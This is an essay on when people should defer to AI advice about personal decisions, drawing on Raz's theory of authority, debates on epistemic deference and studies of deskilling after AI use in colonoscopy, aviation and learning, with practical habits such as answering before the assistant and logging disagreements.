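Even a person who can value her options might do better by letting somebody else decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when this is justified. His *The Problem of Authority* centers on how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could ever be justified. He answered that authority must serve the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions. Following the authority must help a person act better on the reasons she already has. The authority must base its directives on those same reasons. And getting the matter right must be more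 important than deciding it for oneself.

Raz thought that when these conditions hold, a directive gives a person a reason to do as directed and also a reason not to act on her reasons for doing otherwise. If she reconsidered the question each time, she would lose the benefit of having an authority.

Raz wrote about commands from bodies such as governments, which claim a right to obedience. A chatbot has no such right, so his theory applies to it only by analogy. But he compared following authority to taking advice or using a technical device, and argued that a person who does any of these still relies on her own judgment, because she uses it to decide whom or what to follow.

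Whether the conditions are met depends on the kind of advice. Someone choosing between two index funds wants low costs and a sensible spread of risk, and an AI system that applies tested advice will probably serve those aims better than her own guess. Few people would feel they had lost anything important by not picking the fund themselves. The advice about the nurse's job offer fails at least one condition and probably all of them. Nobody has shown that people regret fewer moves when they follow a chatbot. Her assistant never asked how she ranked her goals, so its recommendation didn't rest on her reasons. And many people think they should decide for themselves where to live and work.

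Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby argues that this fits badly with other parts of Raz's work, and Placani also criticizes the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Whether or not the requirement holds for governments, it is hard to avoid for AI advice. A government can make people comply even if they doubt its legitimacy, but a chatbot's user can only decide whether to follow its advice based on her own beliefs about its reliability. If nobody has published how often its advice turns out well, she has no sound basis for handing over the decision.

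### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from actions to beliefs in a 2012 book. She argues that when a person recognizes that an authority believes something, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons for and against it. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that a person should weigh an authority's belief as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, along with the rest of what she knows.

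Numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a person is right 60% of the time. Their mistakes are unrelated, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the person replaces her reasons, she will be 80% confident in the adviser's answer whatever she thought herself. If she weighs both views, her confidence rises to 86% when they agree and falls to 73% when they disagree:

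0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

She still has more reason to believe the adviser. But suppose the step it recommends is risky enough that she should take it only if she is at least 75% sure. She would then go ahead if she let the adviser's recommendation replace her own reasons, but hold back if she weighed her reasons alongside it.

Weighing is more accurate if she knows how good her own judgment is. If she wrongly thinks she is also right 80% of the time, she will treat every disagreement as a coin toss and lose the benefit of the better adviser. She may also count the same reason twice, once in her own judgment and again in the answer of an assistant she has already explained it to. Replacing one's reasons avoids both errors, which makes it attractive for people who overrate themselves, as many of the bail judges and hiring managers seem to have done.

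Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside may have no way left to notice that an authority is misleading her. One of Lackey's examples is the predatory expert, who has real knowledge but abuses the trust it brings. Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's view, in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Hexsel argues that accepting this version doesn't leave people defenseless against such experts.

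Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI systems and sides with Lackey. Lange thinks that AI makes the dangers of replacing one's reasons worse. A system's good record can make it seem infallible, and it may show none of the hesitation or muddle that gives away a human expert who is out of their depth. Lange proposes that people defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

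- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The last exception resembles Meehl's broken-leg case but is much easier to satisfy, because almost anyone can think of something the system may have overlooked. Lange also mentions telling the system the missing reason and asking again.

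People also disagree about whether a chatbot can be an authority at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be an authority without being an expert in the human sense. But a system would still have to earn that authority. Lange expects few current systems to qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy in a particular area and some way for users to detect failures. In the nurse's case, the 35% forecast falls under the first exception, since nobody has tested how well the assistant predicts regret after a move.

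Zagzebski's and Lange's arguments both depend on a record of accuracy, so neither gives the nurse a reason to replace her ranking of goals with the assistant's.

### The worth of choosing for oneself

Some philosophers think that deciding for oneself has value even when the decision is poor. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a sensible adult's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if another way would be better in itself. Raz's third condition reflects a similar idea. As Kirby explains it, people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they choose. If someone married a partner because a reliable system picked them, the marriage might go well and still lack some of the value that comes from choosing for oneself.

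Robert Paul Wolff went further, arguing that accepting authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, an article on his dispute with Raz, connects this view to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's concern that obedience can make people lose their sense of responsibility. A mother who tells her daughter that they are moving because the assistant said so has given up some of that responsibility, even if the move is a good idea.

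Yet some people seem glad not to decide for themselves. Levitt suggests that his participants may have settled their decisions by coin toss because they would regret a bad result less if they hadn't chosen it. Raz could say that they used their own judgment in agreeing to the toss. But the result of a toss doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, so it fails his conditions for authority, and following it is sensible only when the options really are about equally good.

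The value of choosing for oneself is a reason to consider the reasons for a recommendation before acting, and it weighs against deferring to advice more than against agreeing with it. If the nurse thinks through the recommendation, finds that it fits her goals and follows it, she has decided for herself just as much as if she had refused. If she did the opposite of what the assistant said merely to prove her independence, its advice would still control her choice.

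How much the right to decide for oneself should count depends on the decision. Choosing a career or a partner expresses a great deal about who someone is, while working out a safe dose of medicine expresses very little, and a mistake could be fatal. Other people's interests also limit the right. A nurse may risk her own happiness for work she loves, but if her daughter has to change schools and has a bad year as a result, the nurse's right doesn't settle how much that year should count.

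### Advisers that share a person's reasons

If people care about making their own decisions, they may want an adviser to share their values more than to endorse their choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people in the US and UK. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values supported different options. Three AI advisers answered every dilemma, and the questionnaire determined how each adviser would match the participant.

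One dilemma might be whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who chose family time because she cared most about those close to her, one adviser matched both her decision and her reasons, recommending family time because being present is how she cares for her children. A second matched only her decision, recommending family time because turning down this promotion would leave her free for a bigger one. The third matched only her reasons, recommending the promotion because the money would help her care for her children in the long run.

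Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing the advice. The table gives each adviser's share of the choices among people who picked one, and the share of choices in which they wanted none.

| Use of the adviser | Matches both | Decision only | Reasons only | Wanted no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
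| Asking about a dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | not an option |
| Consulting on a personal matter | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Drafting a message to a friend | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Acting alone in a personal matter | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |

When people were only asking for advice, they most often chose the adviser that used their own values to argue for the other option. Its lead was moderate, since choosing at random would have given each of the three advisers 33%. In the new tasks, no adviser was reliably ahead. People also became much less willing to use any adviser as its control increased. Those with the strongest preferences between the competing values refused a draft most often (41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest).

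Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative based on what they care about. That would count against the idea that users only want approval, although people have preferred flattering answers in other studies. But the researchers inferred what participants would do in each dilemma from the questionnaire instead of asking them, so the adviser that supposedly disagreed with someone may sometimes have recommended what that person wanted. The choices were also hypothetical, and the preference seemed stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success than in those that set independence against conformity or security.

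The nurse could still use this approach by telling the assistant what matters most to her and asking for the best case for accepting and the best case for declining, each argued only from those values. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether such advice leads to better decisions. But if the case for the option she had rejected persuades her, she will have changed her mind for her own reasons rather than deferred to the assistant.

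## Keeping the ability to override

The nurse can weigh the assistant's case for staying against her own reasons only if she still has reasons of her own and can judge them. Someone who takes every small question to an assistant for years may be out of practice when a large one comes up. The ability at risk is *override skill*, which means telling the cases where a recommendation is wrong from those where it only feels wrong. It draws on four abilities:

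- forming a view of the decision without help
- noticing an exceptional fact
- knowing how often one's own disagreements prove right
- knowing one's goals

A person can have some of these without the others. The bail judges formed views in hundreds of cases, but most apparently never learned how often they were wrong to disagree with the algorithm. The nurse may know exactly what she wants from her work but not how well she predicts her own regrets.

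AI probably threatens each ability in a different way. Forming a view takes practice, which people can lose when an assistant forms the view for them. Noticing an exceptional fact depends on knowing what is normal, so someone who hasn't compared rents in years may not see that a figure in the assistant's budget is far too low. Few people have ever known how often they are right when they disagree with advice, and a person who always follows the advice will never find out. People's goals can also drift toward the assistant's, as seems to have happened to the users who adopted a chatbot's standards for spending and dating.

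### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may lose the ability to do the work well. Yet the operator has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later summary under the same title, concludes that the situation calls for "a more, not a lesser skilled operator."

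Mistakes are harder to notice in life decisions than in a chemical plant, because no alarm sounds when an assistant misjudges a marriage. But people also have less skill to lose than a plant operator did, since hardly anyone has had regular practice at major decisions such as moving to another city. An assistant instead takes away practice on smaller matters, such as whether to lend a friend money or how to answer a difficult colleague. The assistant is also still available when its advice is wrong, so the nurse will seldom have to manage without AI but will often have to judge an answer that is already on her screen.

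### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the same doctors worked with or without the software, depending on the date. In examinations done without it, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

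*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial in Norway with three phases in a fixed order. Doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their detection rates did not clearly change between the first phase and the last.

The odds ratios in the table compare unaided detection after AI with unaided detection before it, allowing for differences between doctors. A ratio below 1 means detection fell.

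| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 3,274 (of 5,013 in all) |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | While the doctors also used AI on other days | After AI was gone |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before and after, experienced doctors | 28.4%, 22.4% | 28.3%, 27.2% |
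| Detection before and after, inexperienced doctors | none took part | 31.9%, 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, experienced doctors (95% range) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Odds ratio, inexperienced doctors (95% range) | none took part | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But a before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the four centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues found much the same drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

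Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain why doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the software on, when they had found them in 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Software that helps people find adenomas should have raised the rate. The drop could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors had become less careful even with AI running, or the patients had changed.

The Polish study was also small for its purpose, and its researchers had not calculated a sample size in advance. With 795 examinations in one group and 648 in the other, a drop must reach about 4.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true drop were three points, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and the measured drop would then be at least 1.5 times the true one. The reported drop of six points may therefore be too high even if the effect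 is real.

The Norwegian trial was better planned. Pedersen and colleagues aimed to include enough examinations for an 87% chance of detecting a five-point rise while doctors were using AI. But its finding of "no change" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the range in the table for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23% and overlaps with the Polish range. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while using it. If they were mostly ignoring the software, they had no chance to become dependent on it.

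The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, with their detection rate rising from 31.9% to 39.5%. But three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed. Those three had lower rates than the others from the start, which explains why the group's overall rate seems to end higher than it began, at 36.3%, while the odds ratio barely changes. All seven were still learning, and about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

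The outcomes measured in Norway and Poland differ. Norway's registry counts only polyps of at least 5 mm, but AI mainly helps doctors find smaller ones, so the trial could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find small polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, although they were too rare for a precise comparison.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' lapse may be temporary and disappear once AI is gone. That seems the most natural way to reconcile the two studies. Doctors who expect to have AI help again soon may look less carefully without it, even if they haven't lost the skill. A third study, by Okumura and others, followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection held up. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but over three years the doctors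 could also have improved for other reasons.

The Polish team has since described its work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job once a tool handles one part reliably. They argue that this does harm only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or misleading. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) grades the Polish finding as a "signal," a label for results from single studies or designs open to confounding.

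### What pilots forgot

Research on pilots suggests that skills that rely mostly on looking, such as spotting a polyp, may fade differently from those that rely mostly on thinking, such as deciding whether to change jobs. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the flying was automated. Testers introduced failures and graded the pilots' responses. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

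The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even if they said they rarely practiced. Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* reports that they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike, while cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation."

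If that distinction holds in general, the ability to override is one of those that fade. But the study included only 16 pilots, and it had no comparison group who had flown those years without automation, so it can't show how much of the trouble the automation caused.

### Experiments on learning and reasoning

Recent chatbot experiments do have comparison groups, though most last minutes rather than years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Half could ask GPT-5, which already had each solution, and half worked alone. The first group then lost access to GPT-5 without warning, and everyone got three more problems.

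In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. The first experiment probably overstated the difference. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve easy problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, tested basic skill before the assistant appeared. This time the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

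The loss was concentrated among people who had mostly asked for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had started with similar scores, but each person chose how to use the assistant, so less motivated people may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, which would make it easy to stop trying. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, but it has the same limitation because they chose whether to ask.

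People can easily mistake missed practice for lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes measuring two quantities that people often confuse: how much worse someone does when the tool is switched off today, and how well people judge new cases later, without AI, compared with people who spent the same time on something else. Suppose people judge 60% of claims correctly before they start using AI, 80% with it, and 60% a month later without it. Their accuracy drops 20 points when the tool is switched off, but they are as accurate as they were at the start. If another group practiced unaided for that month and now gets 66% right, the AI users are six points behind where practice would have put them.

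Much of the evidence on education concerns this second kind of shortfall. Trattner describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better at math practice but worse on a later test taken without AI. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely removed the harm. Strömberg and others followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam results. That estimate depends on assumptions about how early adopters of AI compare with later ones. *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes Shen and Tamkin's trial of 52 novice programmers, in which those who had AI help understood new material less well, particularly if they used it passively.

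Not every study finds harm. Trattner also cites work by Karny and others in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI helped them while it was available, and afterward they did neither better nor worse than before. This task is closer to a life decision than a fractions problem is, but it is still a scored laboratory exercise.

None of these studies measured how well people override AI advice about their own lives. Most tested whether people could do a task after the AI was taken away, whereas a person who overrides advice has to judge it while it is in front of them. The results give a reason to expect that people will get worse at forming a view unaided if they stop doing it. They provide almost no evidence about whether people get worse at noticing exceptional facts or at knowing what they want.

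### Asking for a verdict

If asking for answers does more harm than asking for hints, it matters which one people ask for when the question is personal. Cheng and colleagues sorted personal requests to chatbots into four tasks. In each, a person can ask for a verdict or for help in judging. They describe asking for a verdict as using the model as an oracle. The examples here are requests the nurse might type.

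| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help in judging |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Is my manager trying to push me out?" | "What else could explain these emails from my manager?" |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | "Is it selfish to move away from my mother?" | "How do people who disagree about leaving a parent see it?" |
| Choosing an action | "Should I take the job?" | "What are my options, and what might follow from each?" |
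| Expressing oneself | "Write a message telling my mother I'm leaving." | "Here is my message to my mother. Make it gentler." |

In both public collections of chats that Cheng and colleagues examined, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging what is right. Requests about what to do were more evenly split. The nurse might be careful to ask for options about the job, yet let the assistant tell her what her manager meant or whether she is being selfish, and those answers affect her decision just as much.

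People also misjudge how they use AI. Before seeing an analysis of their chat histories, the 52 volunteers ranked the ways they used it, and only 12 correctly named their own most common use. When asking for some kind of verdict was among a person's three most common uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the kinds of help in judging. As a group, the volunteers ranked having AI decide for them third, though it was the most common use. They ranked getting help to think through a judgment second, though it was second to last.

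Different readings of the categories may explain some of this gap. Cheng and colleagues used plain wording to limit the problem, and nearly all the volunteers accepted the results as accurate. About two-thirds said they were surprised, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they wanted to. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did. One said they handed decisions to AI mainly when they were under stress or facing something big. If that is common, people get less practice at forming a view on the decisions where they most need one.

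An assistant's manner seems to affect how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analyzed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked with a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. Requests for verdicts made up about 5.5% of messages to the flattering and challenging chatbots and 4.4% of messages to the third. The difference is small, but people were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' behavior probably caused it.

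An AI's recommendation can be useful even to someone who doesn't plan to follow it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they had already wanted. The nurse could read "decline the offer" and notice whether she feels relieved or let down. This takes little effort, and she would be using what she knows about her own goals. But relief could also come from being spared a frightening change, so her reaction is only a clue to what she values.

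### Answering before the assistant does

The simplest way for people to keep forming their own views is to write one down before asking the AI. The nurse could take ten minutes to note what she would do, how likely she thinks she is to regret it, and which single fact would change her mind. Trying to name that fact makes her look for an exceptional one before the AI's answer can steer her attention.

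There is little direct evidence. Trattner has proposed an experiment in which some people see the evidence and must record a judgment before the AI shows its own, while others see the AI's answer first. It would later test everyone on new claims without AI. Sánchez also proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting a system. The fraction experiments support the idea indirectly, because people who did the work themselves kept their ability to do it.

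Writing an answer first may also make a person stubborn. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants choose an answer to each personal finance question before seeing the AI's advice, which was always sound. In the later part of the session, people who rated their own financial skill highly and received advice every time switched to the AI's answer in only 41% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that answering first caused the stubbornness. It does show that an independent first answer doesn't guarantee a good final one.

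### A log of disagreements

People need a record to know how often they are right when they disagree with an assistant. Meehl wanted clinicians to keep a similar count of the cases they felt surest about. A person can write down each disagreement, how confident they are, and the eventual result. Here is part of a log the nurse might keep.

| Question | Assistant | Nurse (confidence) | Result | Who was right |
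|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will my daughter still be going to swimming in six weeks? | No | Yes (90%) | Yes | Nurse |
| Will the car repair cost less than $600? | Yes | No (60%) | Yes | Assistant |
| Will my manager cut my night shifts if I ask by email? | Yes | No (80%) | No | Nurse |
| Will my mother use her walking frame every day? | Yes | No (90%) | Yes | Assistant |
| Will the cheaper phone plan cover our data this month? | No | Yes (70%) | Yes | Nurse |
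| Will the landlord fix the boiler within two weeks? | Yes | No (60%) | No | Nurse |

Since every question has only two answers, the nurse gains by trusting herself only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose that after a year she has 12 entries and was right in eight. Even someone who was no better than a coin toss would get eight or more right about 19% of the time. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%, so she could be worse than the assistant or far better.

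To show that she really is right two-thirds of the time, she would need about 70 disagreements, which would take six years at one entry a month. Even then, she would have a one-in-five chance of an inconclusive result. If her true rate were 60%, she would need about 190 disagreements, which would take 16 years. Either way, the company would have replaced the assistant many times by then.

A short log can still expose gross overconfidence. Suppose the nurse was 90% confident in four of her 12 entries and was right about two of them. If she were well calibrated, she would get two or fewer right only about 5% of the time. She would have good reason to trust her next feeling of near-certainty less, long before she knew whether her disagreements helped overall.

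For the log to work, the nurse has to write each entry before she knows the result. She also has to include the disagreements in which she deferred to the assistant, or she'll learn nothing about them. She should choose forecasts whose results she will see whatever she does, since she can't score "I would have regretted moving" if she stays. Disagreements about what matters don't belong in the tally.

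Each entry takes a few minutes, and the habit works better for questions that resolve quickly. Someone who is good at predicting what a landlord will do may not be good at predicting life in a new city. AI companies could solve the problem of too few entries by pooling many users' records, with permission. The pooled records would show how often people are right when they disagree with the AI on each kind of question, as the bail study did for judges. Each user would still have to guess whether they were better or worse than average.

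### Deciding some matters alone

Airlines keep pilots in practice partly by having them switch off the automation from time to time. Hospitals could do something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and separate checks of how well staff perform with and without it. Two other doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, suggest regular sessions without AI for trainees, but none of them had tested the idea.

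For the nurse, this would mean keeping a class of decisions for herself, such as how to settle arguments at home or how to spend her days off. She could expect some benefit for the same reason as from answering first, but no advice would arrive afterward to correct her, so she would miss whatever the assistant would have caught. She can limit the harm by choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and whose results she will see soon, which also makes them better practice.

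The pilots' results suggest choosing carefully what to practice. The pilots had kept their manual and visual skills but lost some of their thinking skills, so turning off the autopilot only to steer might have preserved the wrong ones. Likewise, picking a restaurant without AI does little for the ability to judge a job offer. Deciding whether to take an extra shift, which involves weighing money, tiredness and family, is closer to what the nurse will need. She should not work out a medicine's dose on her own just for practice.

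### Asking for considerations

Someone who wants both help and practice can ask the assistant to lay out the options, their likely consequences and the points on each side without recommending one. The person then weighs the options themselves. The best evidence for this approach is the math tutor that guided students, because students were randomly assigned to use it. The better results of people who asked for hints about fractions also support it.

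A person who asks an AI only for considerations gets practice at weighing them but may decide less accurately. This drawback is serious because weighing is the step people do worst, as Einhorn's pathologists showed. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better on those cases if they had adopted the model's answers.

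On most personal questions, the nurse would probably lose less by asking only for considerations, because no one has tested the verdict she would be giving up. She would lose more on a question like how to spread her retirement savings, where the standard advice is good and her own weighing mainly adds noise. For questions like that, she could ask for considerations first and the verdict afterward.

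An assistant may need explicit instructions to hold back from giving a verdict. Cheng and colleagues found that telling models to think about users' long-term goals did not do enough to stop them from giving verdicts. They also tried stating the user's aim, for example that the person wanted to work the matter out alone. This changes what the assistant writes, but they did not test whether such answers made people better at deciding.

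### Planted errors

Airport X-ray screeners seldom see a real weapon, so their software sometimes adds an image of one to the scan of an ordinary bag and then tells them whether they caught it. This keeps them looking and gives them feedback they rarely get from their normal work. In principle, an AI assistant could do the same by occasionally including a mistake in its advice and revealing it a moment later.

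An exercise like this may be necessary, because general warnings that a system makes mistakes don't seem to be enough to help people spot them. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's erroneous advice.

But an assistant that occasionally lied about a person's savings or medicine would be dangerous, because the user might act before the correction came or stop trusting good advice. It would be safer to use old or invented cases. For example, a friend could change one figure in a budget the assistant has drawn up and ask the nurse to find it. This would give her practice at the kind of checking that helped the child-welfare workers catch wrong scores. It wouldn't help her judge a forecast of regret, because nobody knows the right answer and so nobody can plant an error for her to find.

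### Assistants that sometimes decline

An assistant could also leave some questions to the user. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to this by having 455 participants each make eight decisions on matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement plans. For some participants, the AI answered "No advice available" on two randomly chosen questions partway through, while the others received advice every time. The researchers measured how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where both groups got the same advice.

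| | Advice every time | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Confident participants who got advice only some of the time reported less mental effort and didn't grow tired of the advice, as those who got it every time did. The small drop in effort among less confident participants could have been chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy at the start made no detectable difference.

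The experiment provides evidence about accepting advice, but it did not test whether anyone kept or gained the ability to decide alone. The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting it could never make an answer worse. With an assistant that is sometimes wrong, being more open to advice would also lead people to accept some bad advice. The AI also declined at random, whereas a useful assistant would decline when it had no good basis for an answer.

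An assistant that did so would give its users practice on the questions where its own view is least useful, so they would lose little. But silence can leave people without help if they came to the assistant because they had nobody else to ask. The nurse could tell her assistant to give figures for rent and pay, to say when it has no sound basis for a forecast, and if so, to list what she might find out instead. It would then give her no percentage for regret, and she would have to call her former colleague at the city hospital.
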